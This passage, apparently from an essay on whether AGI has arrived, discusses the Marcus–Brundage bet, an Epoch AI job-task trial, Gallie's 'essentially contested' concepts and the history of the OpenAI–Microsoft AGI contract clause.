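| Expert | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient people | Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write screenplays worthy of an Oscar; make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize; convert mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check |

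The tasks shouldn't need ten separate systems, though people may adapt a system to each task at a reasonable cost, such as a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A panel of judges will decide the bet. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen so the bet wouldn't depend on progress in robotics.

Marcus and Brundage agreed that success at eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality. They didn't say that failure would be strong evidence against it, and, as with the mirror test, it wouldn't be. Only six of the tasks are at the level of ordinary adults or experts, so a system has to manage at least two of the four that test the limits of human ability. Hardly anyone could do all eight. One of their readers commented that the prize-worthy books, screenplays and discoveries verge on superintelligence.

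According to a forum post by gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote in September that, as far as he knew, no AI had done any of the bet's ten tasks. That was already a strict reading, and it has become harder to defend. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came with a version that a computer could check, although the bet requires success on twenty papers from different areas of mathematics. The proof also looks like a discovery of the highest rank, but the terms allow only "little or no human involvement", and Alpöge guided much of the work. Astra quickly learned the small games of ARC-AGI-3, but the bet covers almost any new video game.

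### Tasks from a real job

A researcher at Epoch AI took a more practical approach and tested how close AI was to taking the researcher's own job. The tasks came from that job and required long-term planning, creativity and taste, which matter a lot in the work and should be relatively hard for AI. The researcher spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI to do each task on its own, analysed where it fell short, and forecast when the results would be good enough to use.

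A trial like this tests judgement, which the olympiad problems in the expert tier hardly do. But its result depends on one person's tasks and taste, and the researcher acknowledged that more effort could have improved the AI's performance. If a model fails after an hour, it may be because nobody has yet found a good way to use it.

Failures at real work would count most against the claim that AGI has arrived as OpenAI's charter defines it, because that definition is about economically valuable work. They would count less against Chen and colleagues' argument, because most generally intelligent people couldn't do an Epoch AI researcher's job either. But such failures would weaken the claim that models had reached the expert level, at least for work with no clear right answer.

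### A boundary that blurs as it gets closer

The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving compares talk of AGI with driving to the Bay Area. From Chicago, the destination is clear enough, because everyone agrees that it lies far to the west. Near the end of the journey, passengers who agree on where the car is may still argue about whether they have arrived, because one thinks the Bay Area begins at the county line and another won't count anything before San Francisco comes into view.

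The comparison explains how "AGI" could work tolerably well as the name of a distant goal but badly as the name of an event, and why better machines have produced more disagreement about the word. "Bay Area" is vague in the philosophers' sense that no further facts would settle its borderline cases. Chen and colleagues accept that AGI is vague too, and that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but they point out that this doesn't matter in clear cases. Nobody needs an exact definition of "tall" to know that a seven-foot basketball player is tall.

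Vagueness doesn't fully explain the dispute over whether AGI has arrived, because current models don't fall between a calculator and a person on every ability. They are far better than most people at mathematics but worse at noticing which coffee mugs are steaming. The platypus posed a similar problem for the European naturalists who saw the first specimens. It clearly had fur like a mammal's and a bill like a duck's, which they had never found in the same animal, so they had to decide which features mattered.

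*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* used several definitions of AGI to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on performance. It did not hold under those based on levels of capability, psychological theory or efficient learning, and it could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers. The paper's evidence came from 2024 and 2025, so Astra's efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 might now change the verdict under definitions based on efficient learning. More of the definitions would then agree for now, though they would still measure different things.

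### Gallie's conditions

Some philosophers think that certain concepts produce disputes that no evidence can end. In 1956 W. B. Gallie called them "essentially contested". One of his examples was democracy. Some people think it consists mainly in the power to vote governments out, others in the equality of citizens, and others in active participation. All of them can defend their view with good reasons, and all of them claim to be the true heirs of the same tradition. Gallie gave seven conditions for such a concept:

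| Gallie's condition | Does "AGI" meet it? |
|---|---|
| The word credits something with a valued achievement | Mostly, since Huang used it to congratulate OpenAI, though others use it as a warning |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes |
| People can reasonably rank the parts differently | Yes, as in the dispute over how much memory should count |
| The achievement can change in ways nobody can predict | Yes, since few people expected it to come from predicting text |
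| Each side knows that others dispute its use, and defends its own against theirs | Often, though Huang offered no definition to defend |
| All sides accept the authority of an original example | Doubtful |
| Continued competition helps to sustain or develop what was good in that example | Unclear |

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds that "intelligence" has several of these properties but leaves open whether the people disputing its meaning share an original example. Gallie needed that condition to distinguish one contested concept from two concepts with the same name.

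Chen and colleagues treat people as the paradigm of general intelligence, as do Hendrycks and colleagues. But LeCun denies that people are general at all, and Legg and Hutter defined intelligence without reference to them. The term also has two origins. Gubrud was concerned with machines that could replace people, while Goertzel wanted to revive the ambitions of early AI. To that extent, "AGI" seems to name two concepts, and people can avoid an argument by saying which they mean.

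AGI fits Gallie's last condition somewhat better. Arguments about AGI have produced useful distinctions, such as the one between breadth and level of ability. They have also produced a lot of repetition, and people who move the boundary each time a machine crosses it, as in the AI effect, are not developing the concept.

The philosopher David Chalmers suggests testing whether a dispute is only about a word by banning the word and seeing what disagreement remains. Without "AGI", Brockman and Goertzel might disagree about little except Astra's creativity, which people could try to test. Marcus and Brundage would still disagree about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027, and the answer will be known by then. Feser and Chen and colleagues would still disagree about whether any machine can understand what it writes. More benchmark results would help resolve the first two disputes but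 not the third.

### AGI by contract

Agreement can fix a threshold that evidence can't. Nobody discovers that people become adults at eighteen, but a legislature can decide it, and then everyone knows who may vote. OpenAI and Microsoft needed a decision of this kind because for years Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traced how the terms changed:

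| Date | What counted as AGI | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | No precise test in the announcement, though OpenAI's charter had a general definition | Microsoft's commercial rights, which covered only "pre-AGI" technologies |
| 2023, as reported in December 2024 | Systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to the earliest investors, about $100 billion | Microsoft's commercial rights |
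| October 2025 | A declaration by OpenAI, which an independent panel of experts had to verify | Microsoft's exclusive rights and its access to OpenAI's research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030 |
| Since April 2026 | No test in the published terms | Nothing in the published terms |

The profit test was relatively clear, but it didn't measure intelligence. Marcus points out in *Is AGI the right goal for AI?* that iPhones have earned Apple hundreds of billions of dollars without being AGI. A brilliant machine that its makers gave away would fail the test, and a collection of narrow but profitable products might pass.

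The panel of experts could have considered intelligence directly, but the announcement gave it no definition, so the experts would have had to settle the disputed definition themselves. Their answer would at least have been final for the purposes of the contract. An independent panel was also fairer than leaving the decision to either company. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reports that revenue sharing would have continued until the panel verified AGI, so OpenAI had a reason to declare it early and Microsoft had a reason to object.

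Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement on 27 April 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. The full contract is not public, but his reading is the natural one, and Brockman's interviewer at Stratechery also believed that AGI was out of the agreement.

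When Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in September that the company had reached AGI, his remark therefore didn't trigger an expert review or put Microsoft's licence at risk. Five months earlier, it could have started a dispute over billions of dollars.
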